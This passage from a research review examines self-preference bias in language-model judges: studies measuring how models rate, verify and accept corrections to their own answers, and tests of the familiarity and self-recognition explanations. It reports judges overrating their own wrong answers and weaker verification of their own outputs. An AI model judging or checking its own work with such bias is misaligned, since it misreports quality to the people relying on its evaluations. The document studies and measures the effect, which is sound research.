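| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 210 | 18.7 | −12.6 |
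| Llama-3.1-8B | 145 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 109 | 46.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 119 | 33.9 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 123 | 43.2 | 0.9 |

In every family, larger models show a bigger gap between how often they vote for their own wrong answers and how often they vote for others' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B voted for their own wrong answers at nearly the same rate, but the 3B model voted for others' wrong answers almost as often.

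The control also reverses the DBG score's ranking by model size. On AlpacaEval, again with Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 49.8%, an excess of −0.2 points. Its DBG score of 41.7 came from poor judging. Qwen2.5-14B had an excess of 9.2 points despite a DBG score of only 2.1. That score seems to have been low because missed wins offset much of the model's unearned credit.

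The most surprising results came from news summaries. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less credit than it gave the substitutes, and GPT-3.5 did much the same. This doesn't necessarily show that the judges are biased against themselves, since a fair judge would also give the substitutes more credit if they were generally better. That is possible because the control requires only that a summary lost, not that it lost by a similar margin. The substitutes for GPT-4 also came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all capable models released after GPT-4.

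Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, especially for tasks where a model's opinion is the standard of quality. For the tasks with checkable answers, they repeated the analysis using only substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average excess from 12.8 to 7.9 points but raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 4.4 to 13.5. The broad pattern held, but the figures for individual judges are sensitive to the choice of substitute. Some also rest on very few cases, such as Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points on maths, which comes from 20 losing answers.

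The benefit of reasoning before giving a verdict also became less certain. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's excess fell from 10.3 points to −4.8 on MMLU but rose from 9.4 to 18.9 on maths. So the improvement that Chen, Wei and colleagues found may have come largely from better judging in general.

### Newer models

Most of the judges above date from 2023 and 2024. Several 2026 studies tested later systems using different standards of quality and reached different conclusions.

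Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether 20 models favor their own answers over equally good ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 requests on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then judged equally good pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers took the rate at which it picked its own answer both times and subtracted the rate at which it picked a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

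Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers and three showed almost no bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the designated answers, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least, with 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of about −23 points.

Llama-3.2-3B scored near zero only because its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order in which the answers appeared. It chose its own answer in both orders 0.7% of the time, and it chose the designated answer in both orders just as rarely.

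The definition of equal quality is also rough. The two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the gap permitted between two "equal" answers. On 1,000 answers chosen to be close calls, human experts agreed with the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time.

The subtraction cancels less of a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, than the researchers hope. In pairs by other models, either answer can be the designated one, so the designated answer would be the longer of the two about half the time, and a judge with a strong taste for length would pick it about that often. If that judge also wrote unusually long answers, it would pick its own much more than half the time. The difference would count as self-preference, although the judge would have liked an equally long answer from anyone.

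*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different models judge the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a clinical search service. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. The main measure compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from the other seven, so writing well does not by itself make a model appear to favour its own text.

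All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest gap, at 0.32. When the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without a list of criteria, the average gap was similar, at 1.26. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

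Ranks limit how large the gap can be. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 0.97, but the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0, so it had only about one place to gain. Ranks are also relative, so when a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down and makes them look undervalued by outside judges. If every judge promoted its own answer by the same amount, this effect would account for about an eighth of the average gap.

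The study's other two measures give different results for the same judges. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A judge can do both if it gives every answer a low score. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competitors, but the other judges ranked them even lower. Doctors have not yet checked any of the rankings, so a model may sometimes be right about its own answer when the other seven judges are wrong.

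*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used human preferences as the standard, collecting them on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. It tested whether judges favoured answers from their own model family more than the human annotators and unrelated judges did. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and author model, the judge favoured answers from its own family by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points.

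Not every model favoured its own answers. Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own, while GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7. The bias was largest for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7). One person labelled each pair and another reviewed the label, so the study did not measure how often two people labelling independently would disagree. This matters most for naturalness and overall quality, where a judge can differ from one annotator without being wrong.

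### Accepting corrections

A model that overrates its own text might also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. For each draft that broke an instruction, they found an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that had written the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A different model also decided whether to accept it, but in a new conversation.

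Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no detectable sign that models defended their own work. When they rejected an edit to their own draft, they nearly always objected to a flaw in the edit, and they gave a preference for the original as the reason in only one of 39 rejections.

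The test was small, and Guey and Bougault say it cannot exclude effects below about 13 points. The comparison is also flawed. Authors from all four model families rejected 14% to 18% of edits, but the outsiders' rate ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on which models happened to judge which drafts. The gap therefore depends as much on how strict the outsiders were as on the authors.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found the opposite on another task with right and wrong answers, in which models checked answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. They sometimes favoured their own correct answers too, but on average by less. The two studies are compatible, because it is easy to notice that a draft lacks a required word once an edit adds it, whereas a model that has misread an image may well misread it again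 when checking the answer.

### Why the results differ

The size of the effect depends partly on how open-ended the task is. In the reruns by Roytburg and colleagues, the control removed about 99% of the measured self-preference on maths, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on truthfulness questions. *PRIMEAPE* also found the largest biases on the most subjective criteria. When the judge can work out the right answer, other factors have less influence on its verdict.

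The choice of opponents also matters, as the formula at the start implies. Yang and colleagues use only pairs of nearly equal quality, where even a mild bias can decide many verdicts. Chen, Wei and colleagues include many pairs of very unequal quality, where the same bias would change few verdicts.

The figures also have different units. The 10.4% is a share of the effect that earlier methods measured, LongCat's 31 points are a difference between two selection rates, and the 1.22 in the medical study counts places in a list of eight. A small share of a large effect can be a sizeable bias. Less than a third of Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference on MMLU remained, but that was still 19 points on the questions it got wrong.

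The largest disagreement is over what counts as self-preference. Suppose a judge model prefers medical advice in short numbered steps, so it writes that way and ranks such answers highly. The medical study counts the result as self-preference if the other judges give less weight to numbered steps, and the DBG score does the same if its panel gives them less weight. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues removes the effect of poor judging, but it removes the effect of preferring numbered steps only if the substitute answers also use them.

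Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that the excess they found may have causes other than authorship. Ansari and colleagues also describe their result as an affinity for a model's own output, which may come from shared style or preferred kinds of evidence. To separate the effect of these preferences from that of authorship, a study would have to give the judge text that has the same features as its own but was written by someone else.

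## Do judges favour low-perplexity text, and does that explain self-preference?

Under the familiarity account, judges overrate text that has low perplexity for them, whoever wrote it, and this causes self-preference. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### Likelihood bias and familiarity bias

In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood bias" to a judge's tendency to rate likely texts higher, and unlikely texts lower, than human raters do. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B rate texts from two tasks that already had human ratings: turning a few database entries into English sentences, and correcting grammatical errors.

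For each text $t$, the researchers subtracted the human score from the judge's score, after rescaling both sets of scores to the same mean and range. They called the difference the unfairness score, $US(t)$. They then took the logarithm of the text's likelihood, $LS(t)$, and measured how well the two agreed across all the texts:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho\left(LS, US\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put the texts in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. A positive score means the judge rates likely texts more generously than people do.

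GPT-3.5 had bias scores of 0.38 on the database task and 0.43 on grammar correction, while Llama 2 had 0.17 and 0.21. On the database task, both models showed more bias when rating relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2) than fluency (0.26 and 0.20). That makes sense if likelihood is a fair guide to fluency but a poor guide to whether a sentence reports the right facts.

This formula uses the likelihood of the whole text, which falls as the text gets longer. A judge that liked short texts more than people do would therefore get a positive score even if it ignored predictability. Another problem is that GPT-3.5's interface did not provide likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. GPT-3.5's ratings followed Llama 2's likelihoods more closely than Llama 2's own ratings did. This fits poorly with the familiarity account, which depends on how predictable a text is to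 the judge itself.

Ohi and colleagues also weakened the link between likelihood and ratings by changing the human-rated examples given to each judge. They replaced eight random examples with eight in which the bias was especially strong. On the database task, Llama 2's bias score fell from 0.17 to 0.02, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Both models' ratings also moved closer to the human ones.

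Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in news summaries and called it familiarity bias. Their data contained 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 articles, with expert ratings for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They sorted the summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity at each level. The results for coherence were:

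| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Summary perplexity, rated by experts | Article perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Article perplexity, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the trend was much steeper for GPT-4. The last two columns show that GPT-4 gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, although it was supposed to rate only the summary. The experts' ratings did not show this pattern, as they should have if unusual articles simply led to worse summaries.

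The perplexities came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so they too measure how predictable a text was for a model other than the judge. Length may matter here as well, but in the opposite direction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes in a study of stories that when a model scores a text without any context, the first few tokens are hard to predict because the subject is still unknown. This raises average perplexity more for short texts, so a judge that prefers longer summaries could appear to favour low perplexity.

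### The link to self-preference

Wataoka and colleagues connected this bias to self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. Eight of the models that had written answers acted as judges.

To measure self-preference, they borrowed a standard called equal opportunity from research on fair classification. A bank's software meets this standard if it approves the same share of creditworthy applicants from every group. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers, and the human vote decides which answer deserves to win:

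$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{humans prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{humans prefer other})$$

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94.5%). When they preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 118 of 278 pairs (42.5%). The difference gives GPT-4 a score of 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open chatbots, also had clearly positive scores. The other five scores were fairly close to zero, and three were negative.

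GPT-4 can look far less biased if the same counts are used to calculate the DBG score, which compares overall win rates. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs, or 90%, and people chose it in 88%, so the bias would be about two points. The equal-opportunity score is much higher because it gives GPT-4's 278 losses the same weight as its 1,960 wins.

Errors in the human votes can also raise the score. Suppose a model's answers are better in 95% of pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. The other answer wins the vote in 14% of pairs, and about two thirds of those votes are mistaken. If the model judged every pair correctly, it would agree with 99% of the votes for its own answers and only 32% of the votes against them, giving it a bias score of 0.67. GPT-4 was not a perfect judge, but its score of 0.520 may greatly overstate how unfair it was.

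Wataoka and colleagues next calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair, for the judge and given the user's prompt. They sorted the pairs into bins by this difference and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each bin. For Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and an Open Assistant model based on Pythia, the judge's choices shifted towards the lower-perplexity answer more sharply than the human votes did. Two other open models, Dolly and StableLM, did not clearly fit the pattern.

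Wataoka and colleagues then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. If a judge favours its own text for some reason besides perplexity, its text should win more often than other models' text with the same perplexity advantage. The same four models showed little difference. Only Dolly and StableLM treated their own text differently. The researchers concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for low-perplexity text.

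This is the best evidence for the familiarity account, but it comes from a narrow set of models. Perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4, the judge with by far the largest bias. The study added several Llama models to check whether the result held for more capable judges, and these also favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no votes on these models' own answers, so the study could not compare how they judged their own text with how they judged other text.

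That leaves four models, and two of them, Vicuna-7B and the Open Assistant model, showed little or no self-preference. The Open Assistant model slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favoured low perplexity in general and its own answers had lower perplexity for it than other answers did. Some other factor must have lowered its ratings of them. The evidence that perplexity causes self-preference therefore comes mainly from Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B.

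The study also measured perplexity but did not manipulate it. Low-perplexity answers may differ from high-perplexity ones in many other ways, and a judge could be responding to any of those differences.

### Tests across model families

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied a bias closely related to self-preference, where a judge favours answers from its own model family. They used models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments. No judge saw an answer it had written.

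To control for answer quality, the researchers compared different judges' scores for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 points out of 1, while the other three judges gave them 0.544, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. The more obvious method of comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the others would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. Most of that gap arises because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

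The judges also assigned much higher probability to answers from their own model family. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for these answers and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

Awuni and colleagues then used a regression to predict the judges' verdicts, controlling for estimated quality, length and similarity of style. The odds of a favourable verdict were about 35% higher when the judge and the answer came from the same family (coefficient 0.299). When they added the difference in likelihood between the two answers, the odds were only about 12% higher (coefficient 0.116). Likelihood strongly predicted the verdicts, but the family effect was still statistically significant.

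The coefficient fell by 61%, but the researchers call this a descriptive result, not a measure of likelihood's causal effect. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. A common cause could also make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. The researchers also measured likelihood imprecisely, using only the first 400 characters of each answer.

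A simple model shows how much this leaves open. Let $F$ be 1 when the judge and the answer come from the same family and 0 otherwise. Suppose the verdict $V$ depends entirely on some property $S$ of the answer, which tends to be higher for answers from the judge's family, and that the measured likelihood $L$ is a noisy reflection of $S$:

$$S = F + u, \qquad V = S, \qquad L = S + e$$

The terms $u$ and $e$ are independent random variation. In a regression of $V$ on $F$ alone, the coefficient for $F$ is 1. With $L$ added, it becomes

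$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(e)}$$

If $u$ has a variance of 1 and $e$ has a variance of 0.64, the new coefficient is 0.39, a fall of 61%.

$S$ could be a style that the judge likes and that happens to be predictable, in which case likelihood has no effect on the verdict. It could equally be the judge's familiarity with the full answer, which the first 400 characters measure imperfectly, and familiarity would then explain the whole family effect. The regression would give the same numbers either way, so the 61% is compatible with familiarity causing all of the effect or none of it.

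### Self-preference at similar perplexity

Another way to test the account is to repeat Wataoka and colleagues' comparison of how a judge treats its own text and other text of similar perplexity, using newer models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether an answer met each item on a list of criteria. They measured how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion it had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to miss a failure in its own answers than in those from unrelated models.

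For each judge, they sorted all the answers into four equal groups by that judge's perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each group. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 in every group. Nine open models had usable perplexities, and most of their own answers fell into the lowest-perplexity group.

| Task | Average ratio of the nine judges, all answers | Combined ratio, lowest-perplexity group | 95% confidence interval |
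|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| Programming | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| Medical advice | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

The first column is a simple average of the nine judges' ratios, so it gives only a rough idea of how much difference the matching made. Among low-perplexity answers, self-preference disappeared on instruction-following, as the familiarity account predicts, but remained substantial on programming. On medical advice, these judges had hardly any self-preference on average even before matching, and the matched ratio was only slightly above 1.

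Pombal and colleagues take the programming and medical results as evidence that perplexity does not account for self-preference. The programming result is the stronger of the two, but each group covers a quarter of all answers, so a judge's own code could still have lower perplexity than the other code in its group. Errors in a strong model's code may also be harder to spot, and this comparison did not match the answers on difficulty. The three higher-perplexity groups contained too little of the judges' own text to give a reliable estimate. In one of them, the ratio for programming was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

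Perplexity also fails to explain some biases that might seem to come from it. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, often with one answer in English and the other in another language. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English, although the prompt told them to ignore the language. This might look like an effect of perplexity, because models may find English easier to predict.

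For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of the verdict was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Taking language into account improved predictions of the verdict most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

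These answers came from a question bank, so the study doesn't directly test self-preference. Its perplexity figures are noisy. A bare answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style before measuring its perplexity. They acknowledge that errors in this step could make perplexity seem less important than it is, and language seem more important. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages because models tend to split words in less common languages into more tokens.

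### What low perplexity may stand in for

The modest correlation in the language study may have little to do with a preference for predictable text. A judge that can answer a question correctly will usually give the right answer a high probability and also choose it. Perplexity would then correlate with the judge's verdicts even if it had no influence on them.

The experts who rated news summaries gave somewhat higher marks to more predictable ones, so low perplexity probably also goes with good writing in general to some extent. The studies by Ohi, Stureborg and Wataoka and their colleagues all try to allow for this by comparing judges with people, but that works only if human votes are about as accurate as the judge's. If the lower-perplexity answer is really better in 70% of pairs, a perfect judge would choose it 70% of the time, while people who make mistakes in 20% of pairs would choose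 it 62% of the time. The judge would seem to have a bias towards low perplexity only because it makes fewer mistakes.

This is unlikely to explain the results for Vicuna and Koala, which were weak judges, but it is a more serious concern for current models, whose verdicts may be more reliable than a single vote from a website visitor. Awuni and colleagues checked for it by adding human judgments of quality to their regression on the 248 pairs that had them. The family coefficient changed only from 0.370 to 0.382. However, their two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labelled, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

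Style could also explain self-preference. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Post-training may have taught GPT-4 both to write such disclaimers and to approve of them. The disclaimer would then have low perplexity for GPT-4, but GPT-4 would favour it because of what it had learned about good answers. Wataoka and colleagues suggest something similar, that GPT-4 may judge answers by how well they fit its policies.

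Awuni and colleagues controlled for similarity of style, and it made no difference. But their measure compared the texts' overall meaning and tone, so it would have largely missed habits such as disclaimers, numbered lists and bold type, which often distinguish one model family from another.

A judge may also favour a text because it agrees with the text's claims. If a model would answer C to a question, an argument for C will usually have lower perplexity for that model than an argument for B, and the model will also tend to vote for C. This could produce self-preference without any bias towards familiar wording, since a model usually agrees with its own answers.

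*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out that some effects are hard to attribute to perplexity at all, such as the change in a judge's rating when only the author's name on a text changes.

### Changing the words

To test whether perplexity affects verdicts, an experimenter has to change a text's perplexity while keeping its meaning and quality the same. Awuni and colleagues say their own study lacks such a test. Mahbub and Feng (2025) come closest to one in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, where they try to make it harder for judges to recognise their own text.

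The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly fiction and magazine articles, and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. They had an outside model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's reasoning with synonyms, then asked the judge to compare the answers again.

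After the substitutions, the judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2, GPT-OSS 20B and GLM-4.5-Air each improved by about three points. The substitutions did not seem to reduce quality, as 2,500 comparisons of original and altered answers by thirty annotators showed no detectable difference. They also had much less effect on judges that had not written the text.

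All of this fits the familiarity account. Methods for detecting machine-written text rely on small changes raising perplexity more for the model that wrote the text than for other models. Swapping two words in an answer should therefore make it less familiar mainly to the model that wrote it. But Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, and they attribute the effect to weaker self-recognition, which would produce the same pattern.

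In their second experiment, they left the judge's answer unchanged and had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both were in the judge's own words. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often than before. The familiarity account predicts the opposite. Paraphrasing by a model tends to lower perplexity, as it did for the personal narratives in *Voice Under Revision*, and the effect should be especially strong when the judge does the paraphrasing. The rival's answer should therefore have become more familiar to the judge and won more often.

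Mahbub and Feng think that the judges relied on whether they agreed with an answer once the wording no longer distinguished the answers. This is plausible, but the paraphrases may also have weakened the rival's argument, since the human check covered only the synonyms. An argument for an answer that the judge considers wrong may also still have high perplexity for the judge, even in the judge's own words.

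They also swapped the reasoning, so that each judge saw its own choice with the rival's reasoning and the rival's choice with its own. The three stronger judges became more likely to accept the rival's correct choice, while the weaker ones became more likely to keep their own incorrect choice. For the stronger judges at least, agreement does not fully explain self-preference, because their own reasoning could lead them to favour an answer they had originally rejected.

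The size of the bias in this setting is also uncertain. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their evaluator quality baseline to the same kind of reading questions, only one of three judges still favoured its own wrong answers over those of other models. That judge, Llama-4-Scout, favoured its own by 6.5 points.

A more direct test would reword each answer in several ways, measure each version's perplexity for the judge, and have people confirm that the versions are equally good. The answers should include other models' text as well as the judge's own. If familiarity is the cause, the same increase in perplexity should lower the judge's ratings of both kinds of text by about the same amount.

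Two judges would make the test stronger. Suppose the first judge assigns a perplexity of 10 to one version and 14 to another, and the second judge assigns 14 and 10. Let $q$ be the difference in quality between the versions, $\Delta_j$ the first version's advantage in log perplexity for judge $j$, and $\lambda$ the effect of familiarity. Each judge's preference for the first version is then

$$s_j = q + \lambda\Delta_j$$

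Subtracting one judge's preference from the other's removes $q$ and leaves $\lambda(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$. Any quality difference that the human raters missed would therefore cancel out if it affected both judges equally. Differences in the judges' taste would remain, since a version may be predictable to a judge because it is in a style that the judge was also trained to favour.

An experimenter could avoid that problem by changing the judge instead of the text. Further next-token training on a set of passages would lower their perplexity for a copy of the judge, without any instruction about what makes writing good. If the copy then rated those passages higher than the original judge did, but rated similar passages outside the training set the same, familiarity would be the likely cause. The passages would have to contain no factual claims, because training might also make the copy treat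 those claims as true.

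## Do models favour text because they recognise it, or are told, that it is theirs?

The main alternative to the familiarity account is that judges favour their own text partly because they recognise it as theirs. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and tried to test it by making models better at recognising their own text.

### Training models to recognise their summaries

The researchers took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each summarised them, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one from another source and asked, in separate prompts, which it had written and which it preferred.

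GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 performed close to chance. Averaged over both orders of the two summaries, GPT-3.5 gave its own summary a probability of 0.535 on XSUM and 0.481 on CNN. Llama 2's figures were 0.514 and 0.505, and on CNN its choice flipped in nearly every pair when the order changed. Recognition was harder when models saw one summary at a time. In that setting, GPT-4 was very unlikely to identify any summary as its own, including those it had written.

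Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer the recognition question on summaries of 500 articles, keeping another 500 for testing. They report that both models passed 90% accuracy. The detailed scores support this for GPT-3.5, at least on the collection it was trained on, but Llama 2's average scores after training were only 0.45 to 0.79.

As a control, they trained other copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. The table gives the average probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to its own summary when asked which one it wrote ("recognition") and which one it preferred ("preference").

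| What GPT-3.5 was trained to pick | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary (XSUM articles) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Its own summary (CNN articles) | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The more readable summary (CNN articles) | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
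| The longer summary (CNN articles) | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels (CNN articles) | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

The better a model recognises its own text, the more it prefers that text, and the control models fit the same linear relationship as the models trained for recognition. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of the training.

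The control results also suggest a less interesting explanation, that the models kept making the choice they were trained to make, whatever the prompt asked. After GPT-3.5 was trained to pick longer summaries, it attributed its own CNN summaries to someone else 83% of the time, probably because it was still picking the longer summary. It is hard to see why else this training would have that effect. The prompts for all these tasks had nearly the same wording and required the answer "1" or "2". If the models trained for recognition did the same thing, they would have picked their own summary even when asked which one they preferred. The two scores would then match without recognition influencing any judgment of quality.

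Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove cause. Control tasks can rule out only the alternative explanations that someone thinks to test, and they believe that proof would require tools for inspecting a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. Their main result suggests that models with better recognition show more self-preference, but not that a model chooses a particular summary because it recognised it. Even before training, though, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the XSUM summaries it recognised, with a rank correlation of 0.41. They also had no human ratings to show how much of the preference was undeserved. When Roytburg and colleagues later reran the experiment, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries less credit than other models' losing summaries.

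In another test, which needed no training, they labelled each summary with its source's name or swapped the two names. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly chose the summary that carried its name. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN, swapping the names lowered GPT-4's preference only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either collection. GPT-4 might have favoured its own name because of the name's reputation, which might also have influenced another model.

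### Can models recognise their own text?

If recognition is a general cause of self-preference, models should be able to recognise more than their own news summaries. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues tested this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) by adapting the security questions that banks use to identify customers. They asked each of ten models to write questions that would help it tell its own answers from other models' answers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that revealed the name of a model or its developer.

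Some models were good at identifying their own answers, and others did worse than chance. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-3.5 could evidently tell the answers apart, but it usually picked the stronger model's answer as its own. Other weak models did the same. The overall pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models were choosing the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

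This makes it hard to interpret a figure like GPT-4's 73.5%. Suppose a model's text is better in 70% of pairs and the model always picks the better text as its own. It will be right 70% of the time without recognising its own writing. Recognition and preference will also be correlated, because both questions measure how the model rates quality.

Models showed some real recognition in the security-question test, but much of it depended on obvious clues. Llama 3 70B often opened its answers with a compliment or an expression of excitement, and Claude Opus with a mild refusal. When answers were limited to 100 words, Llama's accuracy was 67% for answers without such openings, 80% for those with a preamble and 88% for those with a refusal.

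Newer models also did poorly in a test by Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Know Thyself?*, 2025), which used 200 texts from each of ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82% of the time on average for texts of about 100 words, and 72% for texts of about 500 words. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, and chance was 10%.

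The models named the GPT or Claude family in 94% of their guesses about the shorter texts and nearly 98% of those about the longer ones, though these families wrote 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often called these families the best and credited them with good writing. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but it was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model. GPT-5 also ruled out its own name as an answer, writing that no such model had been released as far as it knew.

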